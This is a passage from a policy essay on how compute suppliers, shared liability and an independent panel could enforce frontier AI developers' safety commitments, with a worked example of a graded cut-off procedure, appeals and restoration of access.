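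Heim and colleagues reply that a company should not escape the rules by treating its own use of compute as internal. That is fair, but it leaves open who would cut Google off. A cloud division is unlikely to cut off its own company's researchers, so developers that own their compute would have to risk losing something else, such as a large deposit held by an outsider.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law under which other frontier developers would share the cost if one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it. Riskier companies would owe more. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others, which rivals now lack. Friedman expects that developers might also insure each other, as large American law firms do, and offer better cover to members with stronger safety practices.

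Such a group could refuse cover to a member that broke its safety promises, whoever owned its data centres. This would be a private sanction with a legal foundation, because the incentive would come from a statute. Friedman acknowledges that the sanction would be weak if courts rarely held AI companies liable, because members would not fear the shared bill.

### When the penalty comes too late

The threat of a cut-off works only if the developer will still need its suppliers after the breach. A developer that expected to gain a decisive lead might not care, which is a form of the last-period problem. In the invented example, a three-month cut-off costs the developer at most $4.5 billion. If breaking the promise brought a lead worth $20 billion, even the certainty of being cut off would not deter it.

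A penalty also cannot undo the harm. Cutting off a developer's access to data centres does not recover a model that thieves have copied or that has spread to other computers. Friedman argues that lawsuits have a similar limit, because a company can pay no more than it has and an AI catastrophe could do far more damage than that.

For training runs where a mistake could be irreversible, suppliers would do better to withhold compute before a breach than to penalize the developer afterwards. A cloud company could release capacity for a very large run in stages, each only after an evaluator confirms that the tests so far were complete. The developer then couldn't finish the run on that company's machines without keeping its safety commitment. This is more intrusive than a penalty and would delay honest developers too, so it makes sense only for those few runs.

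### A graded cut-off

A workable agreement would begin with a trigger that both sides could recognise. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that thresholds in AI rules be clear, measurable, verifiable and easy to update. Suppose a developer promises each of its suppliers not to start a training run above a stated size until an outside evaluator confirms that the developer has finished testing its current model. The time limits below are illustrative.

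1. *Finding.* A supplier or evaluator reports a suspected breach to a panel that no supplier or rival developer controls. The panel hears the developer and publishes its decision and reasons within 14 days.
2. *Freeze.* If the panel finds a breach, each supplier stops adding capacity.
3. *Research cut-off.* If the developer has not corrected the breach after 30 days, each supplier withdraws the compute used for training. Models already on sale keep running.
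4. *Full cut-off.* If the developer hides evidence or moves the forbidden work elsewhere, suppliers stop serving it altogether, after giving its customers 90 days to move.

A supplier could also suspend a job immediately if it seemed to be causing serious harm. The suspension would lapse after three days unless the panel confirmed it, so a supplier could not use an emergency to avoid the hearing.

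Stopping a developer's research before its sales protects its customers, much as browsers do when they reject only a certificate authority's new certificates, but it also reduces the penalty. Suppose that losing its research compute costs the developer in the example $1 billion a month instead of $1.5 billion. With full coverage, a 0.9 chance of detection and certain follow-through, a three-month cut-off would have an expected cost of $2.7 billion, which still exceeds the gain of $2 billion. If delays shortened the cut-off to two months, the expected cost would fall to $1.8 billion, too little to deter the developer. The three months should therefore start when suppliers withdraw the compute.

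Cutting off all research would also stop safety work. The panel could let the developer keep a small amount of compute for repairs and safety tests, with an embedded evaluator checking how it was used. Cloud records alone would not prevent abuse, because safety research can look like other research from outside.

The developer could appeal to different panel members, who would have to decide before the research cut-off began. The freeze would stay in place during the appeal, because suspending it would reward delay, as suspensions during appeals do at the World Trade Organization. If the panel had been wrong, the developer would receive compensation from a fund that all the parties had paid into.

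The first decision would also list what the developer had to do to regain access. Once a tester confirmed that the developer had done it, suppliers would have to restore the capacity at the old price, so they couldn't use the breach to negotiate a better deal. The June 2026 order is a partial precedent. Spencer Fane, a law firm, reports that a government testing centre judged Anthropic's new safeguard to be "extraordinarily strong". That gave officials a technical reason to restore access.

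A developer might accept such an agreement to win cautious customers, or to show that its promises were more credible than its rivals'. But it would be taking a risk that Google and xAI could avoid. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it will accept embedded evaluators by itself but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic would probably want a developer with its own data centres to put up a deposit of comparable value before it gave its own suppliers this much power.
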